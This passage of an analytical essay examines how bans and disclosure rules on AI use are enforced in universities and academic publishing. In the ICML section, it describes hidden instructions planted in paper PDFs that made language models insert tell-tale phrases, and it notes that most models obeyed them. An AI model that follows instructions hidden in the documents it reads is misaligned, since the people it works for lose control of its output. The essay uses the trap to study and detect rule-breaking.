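These results look much better than those of Karr and colleagues, who also used Pangram. The threshold probably doesn't explain the difference, because moving it between 0.4 and 0.6 barely changed Karr's figures for Pangram on recent abstracts. The studies also used different AI models, instructions and text lengths, any of which might explain it. The NeurIPS sample was also tiny. If Pangram flags none of ten line-edited passages, it could still flag about a quarter of such passages in the long run.

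The chairs allowed for this by setting high thresholds:

| Windows flagged | Further condition | Decision | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Rejected without review | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had submitted several papers alone, at least one of them scoring this high, or had another paper rejected under the rule | Rejected without review | 79 |
| 50% or more | The authors had declared no AI use, or declared nothing | Rejected without review | 22 |
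| 80% to 90% | None | Asked for evidence | 123 |

Altogether the chairs rejected 178 papers (18.4%), normally with no right of appeal. For another 123 (12.7%), they asked authors to send evidence by June 15. About 300 more papers had at least half their windows flagged, but the chairs took no action. Those authors may have broken the rule too, so the limit the chairs enforced was far looser than the written one.

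Authors who wanted their paper to stay under consideration had to share an online version history and identify a version from before they used AI, one from just after the heaviest AI edits, and the one they submitted. They also had to show that the AI edits had added no new substance and that people had checked the result. The chairs said they would consider other evidence that was as good. The outcome of these appeals does not appear to be public.

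The version history was a better test of the rule than the score because it can show who supplied the substance, but authors with the highest scores had no chance to use it. Some may have written a full paper in Korean and translated it, or had AI line-edit every paragraph, uses the chairs considered borderline. The high thresholds make it very unlikely that many rejected papers were free of AI wording. They are weaker evidence that AI supplied the ideas, since a paper heavily edited by AI can get the same score as one drafted by AI.

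### Evidence other than a detector

Karr and colleagues recommend treating a flag as weak evidence and pairing it with the student's drafts. A tutor has several other ways to find out how an essay came about. The times in this table are rough estimates:

| Evidence | Cost | Main source of error | Privacy burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version history | 15 minutes for each suspected essay | An honest student may not have one | Shows abandoned drafts and when she worked |
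| Writing log | Software for every student, plus time to read the log | Shows that she typed a sentence but not where it came from | Records everyone's typing, including students nobody suspects |
| Oral questioning | 15 minutes for each student | Nerves, weak spoken English or a misunderstood answer | Low, unless someone records it |
| Checking references | Up to 100 minutes for an essay with 20 | A permitted search may have invented the source | None |
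| Supervised comparison work | About 8 hours to read one page from each of 100 students | Time pressure, or language help that the rule allowed at home | Low, if the tutor doesn't upload the work |

Drafts are most useful for clearing people of suspicion. The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023) describes a lecturer named Hahn, who asked a student for the notes behind a paper that Turnitin had flagged. The student immediately produced drafts and highlighted readings, and Hahn concluded that Turnitin was wrong. A lack of drafts proves much less, because some people write by hand or paste a finished text into a new file. If the tutor intends to ask for drafts, she should tell students at the start of term to keep them.

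A writing log is more detailed than a version history, since it can record each keystroke and pasted passage. If the log shows that 800 words were added at once, the tutor has good reason to ask about them. But the student may have written them in another program, or pasted in her own translated paragraphs, which the new rule allows. The log also has to be running before anyone suspects her, so every student has to accept the intrusion for the sake of a few cases.

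Oral questioning tests whether a student understands her essay, but it can go wrong even when she answers honestly. In *Catching the wrong students*, Aformeziem (2026) describes a student at an English university who told a panel that she had looked up synonyms on Google because English was not her first language. The panel recorded this as an admission that she had paraphrased with AI. She complained to the ombudsman for higher education, who partly upheld the complaint. A tutor can reduce this risk by writing down the student's own words and asking about the argument first. The tutor will learn more by asking "Why do you think Peel had changed his mind before the famine?" than by asking "Did you use AI?"

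Invented references are easier to judge. If the student cites a parliamentary speech that doesn't exist, anyone can check this without a detector. The reference may have come from a chatbot that wrote the essay or from one she was allowed to use for searching. Under the new rule a false reference is a breach either way, so the tutor doesn't have to find out which.

Work written under supervision gives the tutor a sample she knows is the student's own, to compare with other work. In a Chinese study that Columbia University describes, researchers followed 26,811 secondary students for 30 months. With generative AI, homework scores rose by 18%, while exam scores fell by about 20% within six months. A gap like this can show that a course's homework marks no longer measure learning well. In one student's work, a gap is only a reason for the tutor to talk to the student, since many people write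 a poor page in a hurry and a good essay over two weeks.

Detectors also pose a privacy risk. A tutor who pastes a student's essay into a website gives it to a company, and Karr and colleagues warn that the tutor must first comply with any privacy laws that apply, such as FERPA in the United States or the GDPR in Europe. Pangram agreed with NeurIPS not to keep any of the papers, but an individual tutor with a free account has no such agreement.

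### Which rules can be enforced

A ban on submitting a whole AI draft is partly enforceable for work done at home. A good detector catches most such drafts if the student has changed little, and it wrongly flags few human essays. The tutor can then ask for earlier drafts and question the student about her argument. Detection works best when the text is long and the rule also forbids heavy AI rewriting, so that no permitted use of AI would produce a high detector score. Students who rework or disguise a draft will often go undetected. Conferences can also catch some careless users with a trap, such as the hidden phrases that ICML, another machine-learning conference, used to identify reviewers who relied on chatbots.

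Lines within the editing range are much harder to enforce. NeurIPS could pick out papers in which nearly every passage looked like AI writing, but nobody has shown that a detector can reliably separate copy-editing from line editing, or a translated paragraph from a drafted one. The tutor's rule has this problem, because it allows AI to rephrase and translate but not to write. A flag on the Corn Laws essay would not be evidence of a breach unless the student had denied using AI at all. Her Spanish draft would be much better evidence, and the tutor could require every student who translates to keep the original draft.

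A detector can't find process-only help. If a chatbot suggests that Peel changed his mind before the famine and the student writes the essay herself, every passage the detector checks is her own writing. She may also have read enough by then to defend the idea well in conversation. A version history that begins with a complete plan might look suspicious, but some students plan on paper first. A ban on AI outlines at home therefore depends on her honesty, because a breach would come to light only if she admitted it or showed someone the chat.

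In supervised work, a tutor can enforce almost any rule, including a complete ban, by controlling which devices students have. But this control covers only the time in the room. A student who knows the question a week ahead can ask a chatbot for an outline, memorise it and write it down by hand. To test whether students can build an argument about Peel themselves, the tutor would have to hand out the question and some unfamiliar sources at the start of the session.

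## What people do when AI is forbidden

In 2026, ICML used hidden phrases to catch reviewers using AI after they had all agreed not to. Reviewers are researchers who judge the papers others submit to a conference, and ICML's organisers gave each of them one of two rules. The conservative rule banned language models at every stage, except for inadvertent use in tools such as search engines and grammar checkers. The permissive rule let reviewers use AI to understand a paper and polish their own wording, but not to assess the paper or draft the review. Under the policy ICML published beforehand, reviewers who broke either rule risked having their own papers rejected.

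Nobody who had strongly preferred the permissive rule had to work under the ban, so a ban on AI at home that relied on people's word should have been most likely to work here.

### Reviewers caught by hidden phrases

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the check worked. For each paper, the organisers picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 they had made, and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any language model to include both in its review. A reviewer reading the paper wouldn't see the instruction, but if she gave the file to a chatbot and pasted its answer into her review, the phrases would usually appear there.

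The list allows about 14 billion pairs, so a reviewer would almost never write the right one by accident. The organisers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one false match among all the reviews under the ban. Someone also read every flagged review to check that the reviewer hadn't just noticed the hidden text and mentioned it. This is far stronger evidence than the detector scores that NeurIPS used to reject papers.

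The check caught 795 reviews by 506 people. Of these people, 398 were reviewing in return for submitting their own papers, and ICML rejected 497 of those papers. Most of the 506 had not handed over all their reviewing to AI. Only 51 had flagged phrases in more than half of their reviews, and the organisers removed those 51 people from the reviewer pool.

Agarwal and colleagues describe the 795 reviews as about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes reviews by people who were allowed some AI. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, report that about 53,000 reviews came under the ban, and the 795 are 1.5% of those. The share of reviewers caught is higher, because each reviewer wrote nearly five reviews on average. About 63% of the 17,886 reviewers worked under the ban, and ICML caught roughly 4.5% of them.

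These figures are a minimum. In the organisers' tests, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but not always, so some pasted reviews would have escaped detection. The method was also public for almost the whole review period, and a careful reviewer could delete the phrases. A reviewer who wrote her own comments and asked a chatbot to improve the English had no need to upload the paper. ICML's rule banned ghostwriting and line editing, but the check could catch little except careless ghostwriting.

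### What the other reviewers admitted

After reviewing ended, Kim and colleagues anonymously surveyed the reviewers, except those ICML had caught. Of the 732 who said they had worked under the ban, 165 (22.5%) said they had used AI anyway. Under the permissive rule, 91.5% reported using it, and 36.5% reported at least one use that the rule explicitly prohibited, such as asking for the paper's strengths and weaknesses.

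A smaller share of reviewers broke the simple ban than broke the more detailed, permissive rule. But many reviewers had chosen their rule, and people who volunteer for a ban are probably more willing to keep it. ICML also punished only those who broke the ban. We can't use the hidden phrases, which turned up in 2.9% of reviews under the permissive rule, to separate the effect of the ban from the kind of person who accepted it.

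The organisers randomly assigned a rule to some of the reviewers who would accept either one. Kim and colleagues ran the detector Pangram on 500 reviews from each of the two resulting groups. Pangram classed 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive rule. The ban therefore raised the share classed as human-written by about 13 percentage points, much less than the survey answers would suggest.

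A separate sample shows how much reviewers' own preferences mattered:

| What the reviewer asked for | Rule she got | Reviews classed as human-written |
|---|---|---|
| The ban | The ban | 59% |
| Either rule | The ban | 47% |
| Either rule | The permissive rule | 37% |
| The permissive rule | The permissive rule | 29% |

Even among reviewers who had asked for a ban, Pangram found some AI text in about four reviews out of ten. Some of this was presumably allowed, because the ban exempted grammar checkers, and a detector can flag a sentence that one has rewritten. But the survey probably missed some breaches. Only 1,311 reviewers answered it, and those who had broken the agreement had a reason not to answer. The true share of reviewers who broke the ban is probably somewhat higher than 22.5%, but nobody can say by how much.

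Reviewers who admitted to inappropriate or doubtful uses of AI often blamed their workload, a lack of time and uncertainty about where the limit was. Uncertainty is a reasonable excuse under the permissive rule, but a weaker one when AI use is "strictly prohibited".

### Asking students whether they cheat

Most students who use AI say they would obey a ban. Times Higher Education reports that in the survey of more than 6,000 UK students led by Edinburgh Napier University, 67% of AI users said they would not use it for any part of an assessment if told not to. Among habitual users, 5.2% admitted using it "most of the time" or "always" when they knew it was forbidden. That leaves a sizeable group who didn't commit to obeying a ban but don't routinely break the rules either.

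Students have little to gain by admitting in a survey that they cheated, so researchers also ask indirectly, for example with a list experiment. Suppose 200 students are split at random into two equal groups. One group gets six harmless statements, such as "I wear glasses for reading", and each student reports only how many are true of them. The average is 2.40. The other group gets the same six statements plus a seventh, "I used AI tools to cheat", and averages 2.62. Since the groups should otherwise be alike, the extra 0.22 must come from the seventh statement, which suggests that about 22% of the second group cheated. Nobody, including the researcher, can tell which students did.

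*How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?* (Newton, 2025) used this method with about 1,250 undergraduates in August 2024, and also asked the group with the shorter list the question directly. It followed the design of *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024), which surveyed students in Vietnam.

| Students | Admitted cheating with AI when asked directly | Estimate from the list |
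|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 9.6% | 23.7% |
| UK | 8.9% | 21.9% |
| UK, AI users only | 11.0% | 26.4% |

In both countries, the indirect estimate is well over twice the direct one. The indirect method protects anonymity but is less precise, because students' answers to the harmless statements vary a lot. The standard error of the 21.9% is about 6.5 percentage points, so the usual 95% range runs from roughly 9% to 35%. The two studies' results support each other, but neither is precise enough to show whether one student in ten cheats or one in three.

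Respondents also had to decide for themselves what counted as cheating. One of Newton's students had AI write an essay plan and said this was not cheating. Another, who is dyslexic, had AI turn research notes into a first draft, then rewrote it, and said this was cheating. About 85% of the students thought they knew their university's rules, but 9% of those asked directly said they had used AI and didn't know whether it was cheating.

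The American survey of more than 95,000 students, which Chirikov, Smirnov and Kizilcec published in *Science* in May 2026, produced a much lower figure. Kapoor reports that at least 9% of the students who used AI had cheated with it, or about 6% of all the students, since about a third did not use AI.

Chirikov calls the estimate conservative. The researchers asked about cheating indirectly, but students still had to recognise that a use was forbidden, and the data come from spring 2024, when fewer students used AI and the tools were worse. The rate was 26% among daily users and 7% among monthly ones. Frequent use may lead students to cheat, or students inclined to cheat may use AI more often. Chirikov says it's impossible to tell which from the survey. If the first explanation is partly right, the overall rate has probably risen since, because far more students now use AI.

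The British surveys conflict less than they seem to. If 67% of AI users would obey a ban, a third might not, and Newton estimates that about a quarter of AI users cheated at least once in a year. Most students can be honest most of the time even if a tutor with 100 essays has a couple of dozen from students who have broken the rule at some point.

### What students do when nobody is watching

Observed behaviour has changed more than some surveys suggest. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) notes that in large surveys since ChatGPT appeared, high-school students have reported little or no increase in cheating. The study instead examined how long students took to answer mathematics questions in ALEKS, an online learning and testing program.

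Their method compares how long students took on two kinds of question. Students can copy a word problem into a chatbot in seconds, but they can't easily do that with a question that requires them to read a graph and move parts of it on the screen. If students had become quicker, or the program easier to use, the times for both kinds should have fallen together. If students were using chatbots, the times should have fallen mainly for word problems.

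Rismanchian and colleagues compared the time students spent on word problems and graph problems, using 12.2 million answers from a test that more than 400 American colleges use to place students in mathematics courses. When the test was unsupervised, time spent on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems in the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. The gap between the two did not change when someone supervised the test in person.

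The scores show the same split. Relative to graph problems, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85% on unsupervised tests and fell by 25% on supervised ones. If half the students had previously got a question right, those changes would raise the share to about 65% or lower it to about 43%. The supervised result is based on only 6,698 answers, and the fall could be anywhere from 2% to 44%, but the opposite movements in the odds are hard to explain without AI.

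A placement test measures what a student can do alone, and a student who cheats on it may end up in a course that is too hard for her. Even so, many apparently used AI when they could. The timing data can't show how many, since a small fall in the average time could come from a few students saving a lot of time or many saving a little.

### Bans in a supervised room

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) tested a closely supervised ban on AI. They brought 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont into computer labs to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay of about 500 words. They randomly chose half the labs to allow AI and forbade it in the other half. Students put their phones away, and two supervisors in each lab watched for forbidden tools.

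About 70% of the students allowed to use AI did so, while 1% of those forbidden to use it later said they had. The supervisors and the instructions together reduced AI use to almost nothing at a college where more than 80% of students already used it.

AI may have contributed slightly more to the forbidden group's essays than the students reported. Pangram classed 6.6% of the text in those essays as AI-written, compared with 0.3% a week later, when the same students wrote without any outside resources. They could search the web during the first essay, so some may have copied from AI-written pages or from the AI summary above Google's search results. A tutor who wants to keep AI out of a supervised essay should probably block the open web too, or provide the sources on paper.

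Allowing AI for one task and banning it for the next also led to rule-breaking. Right after the essay, every student took a short test that banned AI, notes and the internet. Those who had been allowed AI for the essay were more likely to break the test rules, by 9.6 percentage points according to their own reports and 5.6 points according to the supervisors, although the second figure could be due to chance. Using AI may have made them less careful about the rules, but a simpler explanation is that they had just been working with ChatGPT open in a browser tab. In the session a week later, when nobody had AI, neither supervisors nor students reported any violations.

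Some researchers put little trust in a written ban on AI. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* reports a trial that needed test scores earned without AI to measure learning. An honour code or a ban in the syllabus didn't count as protection. An assessment qualified only if staff had a verifiable way to keep AI out, which in practice meant a supervised exam in person.

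The researchers dropped ten of the 54 course offerings that otherwise qualified for the analysis of learning, because the assessments in those ten failed this test. They hadn't planned this exclusion because they hadn't foreseen that students would use AI in assessments. Universities still award grades in courses like those ten, and an employer can't exclude those grades from a transcript.

### Chance of detection, penalty and peers

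The simplest account of deterrence compares what a person gains by breaking a rule with what she can expect to lose. The expected loss is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the cost of the penalty. Suppose a chatbot would save the history student ten hours on the Corn Laws essay, and that if her tutor caught her she would have to repeat the course, at a cost of 150 hours:

| Chance of getting caught | Expected loss | Hours saved |
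|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 hours | 10 |
| 5% | 7.5 hours | 10 |
| 10% | 15 hours | 10 |

On these invented figures, the ban deters her only if she thinks her chance of being caught is above about 7%, and her estimate may be quite different from the real chance. In principle, the university could double the penalty instead of catching twice as many students. But a panel deciding whether to expel someone will want better evidence than one deciding whether to deduct ten marks, so a harsher penalty can lower the chance that anyone receives it.

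If 22.5% of the reviewers ICML didn't catch had also used AI, about 2,900 people broke the ban and ICML caught roughly one in six of them. At those odds, saving a few hours isn't worth the risk of losing a paper that may represent months of work. But the risk depended on how reviewers used AI. Those who pasted in a chatbot's review were likely to be caught, while those who only polished their own sentences ran almost no risk. Nearly three-quarters of the AI users in the survey, counting reviewers under both rules, had used it for polishing.

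In *LLM Use, Cheating, and Academic Integrity in Software Engineering Education*, de Souza Santos, Destefanis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 students about times they had used AI against a course's rules or expectations. The students mostly described programming assignments and routine coursework, often under time pressure and with unclear guidance. Fewer had used it in quizzes and exams, and they more consistently called that use a violation. They saw formal penalties as limited but knew that using AI this way could hurt them academically and professionally.

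de Souza Santos and colleagues also review older research, in which students who had cheated before, thought their peers were cheating or expected not to get caught were more likely to cheat. Honour codes worked mainly where students shared the values behind them. Peers may matter even more with AI, because students talk to each other about which tools they use, and Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone’s using it, but no one is allowed to talk about it*, found that the habits of a student's friends often override official policy.

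A ban on AI can be fragile when students' choices depend on what their classmates do. Suppose a fifth of a class would use AI whatever anyone else did. Another fifth would start if they learned that 20% of the class was using it, and a further fifth if they learned that 40% was. The rest would never use it. Once the students know what their classmates are doing, use rises from 20% to 60%. If the tutor can stop the first fifth, for instance by having everyone plan the essay in class, the other two groups never start. Modest supervision early in a course might therefore prevent more AI use than a severe penalty at the end.

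Publicising violations can strengthen or weaken trust. ICML's organisers hoped that firm action would protect trust among researchers, but their announcement also revealed that hundreds of colleagues had broken their word. A reviewer who had assumed that nobody cheated might feel foolish for complying, while one who had assumed that half did might find a figure of 1% reassuring, even though it was too low.

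### Who pays when only the honest comply

Some reviewers told Kim and colleagues that unenforceable restrictions "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors", and wanted ICML to judge the quality of reviews instead. Others thought a complete ban was the only defensible rule, even if some people broke it, because any permitted use would gradually expand.

Of the reviewers who used AI, 76% said it saved them time, so those who obeyed the ban gave something up. Following the rule was the most common reason non-users gave for not using AI. The ban changed the results very little. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers it had randomly moved to the ban and 26.5% of those left under the permissive rule, and the average scores were almost identical. Reviews were about 7% longer under the permissive rule.

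Authors lost out too. For nearly 30% of the main-track papers, they had insisted on reviewers who would not use AI, but Pangram classed only about half of those papers' reviews as human-written. An author who did not want her unpublished work uploaded to a chatbot cares about more than the final decision, and she could not tell which reviewers had kept their promise.

Among students, the cost depends on how the university awards grades. Suppose 100 equally able students would average 60 marks, with a standard deviation of 10, and that 70 earns a first, the top grade. About 16 would normally get one. Now 25 of them break a ban on AI and gain eight marks each:

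| | Firsts for the 75 who comply | Firsts for the 25 who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 12 | 4 |
| 25 use AI, and 70 still earns a first | 12 | 10 or 11 |
| 25 use AI, and only 16 firsts are available | 8 | 8 |

With a fixed standard, the honest students keep all their firsts, but nearly half the firsts go to a quarter of the class. Under a quota, a third of the honest students who deserved a first don't get one. Something like the outcome in the second row may already be happening. Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in ‘AI-exposed’ degrees* describes a study by Chirikov in which grades rose more for writing and coding done at home than in exams held in person.

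Women appear more likely than men to comply with a ban on AI. Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson surveyed students at the Norwegian School of Economics and found that a ban on ChatGPT would deter women more than men, widening the gap in how much they intended to use it. Women also use AI less to begin with. In the Edinburgh Napier survey, 59% of men and 44% of women called themselves regular users. An unenforced ban could therefore raise men's marks relative to women's. However, the Norwegian students were reporting what they would do, and intentions are a weak guide to behaviour under a real ban.

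Students who obey a ban might also learn less. At Middlebury, those who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a later unaided test, and most of them had used it to explain ideas. But the few who mainly had AI do the writing showed no lasting advantage in the essays they wrote alone a week later. The fall in supervised scores that Rismanchian and colleagues found also suggests that students who let AI do their practice eventually do worse when tested without it.

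The history tutor can use this to protect the students who keep to her rule. If a page of argument written in class counts for 40% of the marks, a student who gained eight marks on the essay by breaking the ban gains only 4.8 overall. If the same student also scores five marks lower in class because she never worked out the argument herself, her advantage falls to 2.8.

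## What people do when AI use must be disclosed, and how that compares with a ban

The history tutor lets students translate and rephrase with AI as long as they list the help at the end of the essay. In most places where researchers have looked, far fewer people declare AI use than appear to have used it, even though a rule like the tutor's ought to be easier to follow than a ban. A student who follows it still saves hours by using the chatbot and spends only a few minutes writing the list.

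### Students who don't declare

King's Business School in London required students to declare any AI use on a form. Chahna Gonsalves, who teaches marketing there, found in 2024 that most did not comply. Kohli, in *Disclosure or Disarray?*, reports her finding as 74% of the students who used AI, but Loughborough University reports it as 74% of students in general.

Suppose 60 out of 100 students used AI. If 74% of the users stayed silent, 44 students hid their use and 16 declared it. If 74% of all the students made no declaration, up to 40 of them had nothing to declare, so at least 34 hid their use. More than half the users stayed silent in both cases.

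Gonsalves told Kohli that the school introduced the form because it didn't know, around 2023, how students were using AI. Nobody could check the answers, and students had "no compelling incentive to be truthful". Gonsalves now thinks universities should focus on telling students which uses each task allows.

A stricter disclosure rule did little better at Louisiana State University. Garcia Ramos, in *Development and introduction of a document disclosing AI-use*, describes a chemistry course where students had to file a form every time they used AI, naming the tool, estimating how much of the work it did, copying out their prompts and explaining why they used it. Students caught using AI without reporting it got zero for the task. Of the 238 students, 60 completed the form, as did three of the 16 in an honours course.

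Nobody measured how many of these students used AI, so the true compliance rate can't be calculated. If 80% of the chemistry students used it at least once, just under a third of those users filed a disclosure, and they may not have filed one every time.

The students who did file could be frank. Garcia Ramos had permission to analyse the forms of 34 students, and about 56% of them reported using AI for more than three-quarters of a task. Most had pasted in the questions word for word. Students used AI most on worksheets that asked for a claim supported by evidence, which gives an instructor good reason to redesign those worksheets, even if most of the class never filed a form. The details were less useful, since some students wrote only "Every question" where the form asked for exact prompts.

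Students also keep quiet about AI when they are allowed to use it. Adnin, Pandkar and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Student and Teacher Perspectives on Undisclosed Use of Generative AI*, surveyed 97 college students who used chatbots for academic work:

| How often they disclosed it | Students |
|---|---|
| Always | 9 |
| Often (about 70% of the time) | 24 |
| Sometimes (about 50%) | 32 |
| Rarely (about 30%) | 23 |
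| Never | 9 |

Taken literally, these answers mean that the average student disclosed about half the time. Since 88 students didn't always disclose their AI use and only 45 lacked clear permission to use it, at least 43 had permission but sometimes didn't disclose. They weren't necessarily all breaking a rule, because the survey asked about disclosure in general and some teachers may not have required it. But 61% of the students said they heavily changed AI text so that it wouldn't look like AI, which is hard to explain as forgetfulness. The researchers recruited through mailing lists and personal contacts, so the percentages may not hold for students elsewhere.

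### One disclosure for every 40 papers

Academic authors have had disclosure rules for almost as long as students have, and there is much more data on what academics do. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) checked 5,114 leading journals in January 2025 and found that about 70% had an AI policy. Of these, 3,556 allowed AI if authors disclosed it, 27 banned it and two allowed it without disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

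He and Bu then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for statements that the authors had used AI in writing. They found 76, or about 0.1%. The share rose from 0.01% in the first quarter of 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025, but AI use grew much faster.

To estimate AI use, He and Bu compared how often certain words appear in human and AI writing. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 1% of human-written abstracts contain the word "intricate", and 11% of AI-written ones do. If 2.7% of new abstracts contain it, a mixture of 83% human and 17% AI abstracts would explain the figure:

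0.83 × 1% + 0.17 × 11% = 2.7%

He and Bu fitted a mixture like this to all the adjectives in the abstracts. For the first quarter of 2025, they calculated that about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI for every one that disclosed using it. Since 0.43% of papers disclosed AI use, this implies that about 17% showed such signs.

The method works only for large groups of papers, so it can't identify individual authors who should have disclosed AI use. It also can't distinguish polishing from drafting, which many journals treat differently. The publisher Wiley requires disclosure when AI substantially edits, develops or translates a manuscript, but not when it gives basic help with spelling and grammar, according to *Generative AI in Publishing*, Yan, Glickman and colleagues' (2026) account of a panel of statistics and medical editors. A Wiley author who used AI only to correct articles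 and prepositions can therefore affect the word counts without having to disclose it.

If 40 papers showed signs of AI, but 12 appeared in journals without a policy and 18 contained only exempt editing, ten would have required disclosure. If one of those ten disclosed its AI use, compliance would still be poor, but there would be nine breaches instead of 39.

The count of 76 is probably also too low, because a few journals collect declarations through the submission system or a cover letter, where readers never see them. The sample was also not random, because He and Bu could get open-access papers more easily than others.

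Authors' use of AI grew at about the same rate in journals with policies and journals without. The policies didn't clearly produce the disclosures either. Two-thirds of the 76 papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with a policy, roughly the share of journals that had one. Some policies may have been too new to affect papers already under way, and He and Bu didn't know when each journal had introduced its rule.

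### Where authors do disclose

Disclosure is common in some places. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) examined papers from two computer science conferences, ICLR and EMNLP. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) counted disclosures in engineering journals. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) studied 82,829 manuscripts submitted to the JAMA Network's 13 medical journals.

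| Papers | Share that disclosed AI use |
|---|---|
| Journal papers in many fields, first quarter of 2025 | 0.43% |
| Engineering articles, 2025 | 3.7% |
| JAMA Network manuscripts, May 2025 | 4.2% |
| Papers accepted by EMNLP, 2025 | 40% |
| Papers submitted to ICLR, 2026 | 64% |

Computer scientists probably use AI more than doctors do, and they may be less embarrassed about it. But how a journal asks for disclosure also seems to affect whether authors disclose. The engineering disclosures were concentrated at Elsevier, which asks authors to put a separate declaration in the manuscript. ICLR encouraged authors to add a separate section on AI, and EMNLP let them answer in a submission checklist.

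Asking authors directly isn't enough to get full disclosure, though. Since 2023 the JAMA journals have made authors answer questions about AI, so those who used it can't just leave it unmentioned. During the study, from September 2023 to May 2025, only 2.7% declared any use. Of those, half gave language and editing as a reason, and 8.2% said AI had generated or drafted content. Perlis and colleagues think authors probably underreported.

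The gap may have widened since. *2026 AI Guidelines from JAMA* (2026), published by Editage, a company that sells editing services to researchers, cites a preprint estimating that 89% to 90% of biomedical papers showed signs of AI help by the end of 2025. This estimate is far above the 17% implied by He and Bu's ratio, partly because it covers later papers and counts signs anywhere in the full text. It can't show how many authors used AI in a way they had to declare.

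A high disclosure rate doesn't guarantee that the disclosures are informative. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same statement in 95 ICLR submissions that had no authors in common. It was thorough, covering what AI had done, what it hadn't done and who was responsible, but Pangram flagged it as AI-written. The statement may be accurate for some of the 95 papers, but readers can't tell which.

Authors also mostly disclose what readers care least about. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists how necessary it was to disclose AI help with 21 research tasks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (always):

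| Task | Need for disclosure | Share of ICLR disclosures that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | 4.02 | 2.1% |
| Translating the paper | 3.31 | 1.6% |
| Writing or editing code | 2.96 | 16.1% |
| Editing the paper's language | Below 2.5 | 96.5% |

The last column suggests that a journal could drop routine editing from its disclosure rule without losing much that readers want. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest making disclosure optional for tasks like editing and mandatory for those that scored 3.5 or more, such as proposing hypotheses. The column doesn't prove that anyone hid anything, because many more authors edit with AI than generate data with it.

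The respondents also wanted more disclosure when the author had supervised the AI loosely, and less when she had done most of the work and checked the rest. A form that records only which tool she used doesn't show how much of the work she did or how closely she supervised the AI.

Even a careful author may be unable to say exactly what AI did. At the editors' panel, an audience member said they had consulted many models about a hundred times and could no longer tell which one had contributed what. Paul Albert, who co-edits *Statistics in Medicine*, advised reporting just that. Yulin Hswen, an associate editor at JAMA, wanted the tool, version, prompts and dates, because other researchers may need them to evaluate and reproduce the work. Albert's approach is more sensible for a student's essay, which nobody will try to reproduce.

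### Why people stay silent

Adnin and colleagues asked the 88 students who didn't always disclose for their reasons:

| Reason | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Others would judge them | 54% |
| They would be penalised | 44% |
| They wanted an advantage over their peers | 39% |
| They felt that using AI was cheating | 37% |

A teacher can do something about the first two reasons. Suppose a student who had permission to use AI thinks there is an even chance that declaring it will lose her five marks, an expected loss of 2.5. If she says nothing, she thinks there is a 2% chance that the teacher will find out and deduct 60 marks, an expected loss of 1.2. She therefore expects to lose fewer marks by staying silent. The teacher could change this by more than doubling the chance of finding out, which is difficult, or by convincing her that she won't lose marks for an honest declaration.

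Researchers give similar reasons for not disclosing AI use. According to RheumNow, some authors fear biased editorial reviews, don't know how to disclose, or don't think they have anything to report. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a survey of 777 researchers in which some had decided for themselves that their use was appropriate, or thought AI had become too normal to mention.

The fear of being judged for using AI has some basis. In experiments cited by He and Bu, Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use erodes trust, and Reif, Larrick and Soll found that people think less of those who use AI at work. In Mandel and Imas's experiment, people valued art less once they knew AI was involved.

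In another recent experiment, by contrast, disclosure raised trust. Akpinar and colleagues, whose work Mohapatra and Pruthi summarise, showed people research abstracts with different statements about who had written them. Readers rated abstracts written by a person and edited by AI highest for clarity, and those written entirely by AI lowest for quality and trust. When there was no statement, readers speculated about where the text had come from, and a disclosure ended the speculation.

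These results may be consistent if the effect of disclosure depends on what readers assume when an author discloses nothing. Suppose a reader gives 80 points of trust to a text written unaided, 75 to one edited with AI and 40 to one written by AI. If she assumes that 95% of authors who disclose nothing worked unaided and the rest had AI write the text, she gives their texts 78 points on average, and an author who discloses AI editing loses three points. If she suspects that 30% of them had AI write the text, the average falls to 68, and the same disclosure gains the author seven points.

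On these invented figures, authors benefit from admitting AI editing once readers are suspicious enough, but they never benefit from admitting AI drafting. An author whose paper was drafted by AI would do best to say that it only polished the language, so a disclosure rule gives authors the least incentive to be honest about the help that matters most.

There is less evidence about marks. LSE's *Analytical Report AI Use in Assessment in Management Courses* compared grades in two courses where students declared their AI use and found no significant difference between users and non-users. This is mildly reassuring, but AI could have improved the essays enough to offset a penalty for declaring it. Some recorded non-users may also have used AI. A better test would give many markers the same essay, with a declaration attached for half of the markers.

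Evanko and Di Natale's *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* found that editors of American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) journals rejected manuscripts with AI-generated text substantially more often before peer review. That might also make authors worry about disclosing AI use, but the study looked at text that a detector had flagged, whether or not the authors had disclosed it. Weak papers may also contain more AI text, so the finding doesn't show that editors penalize disclosure.

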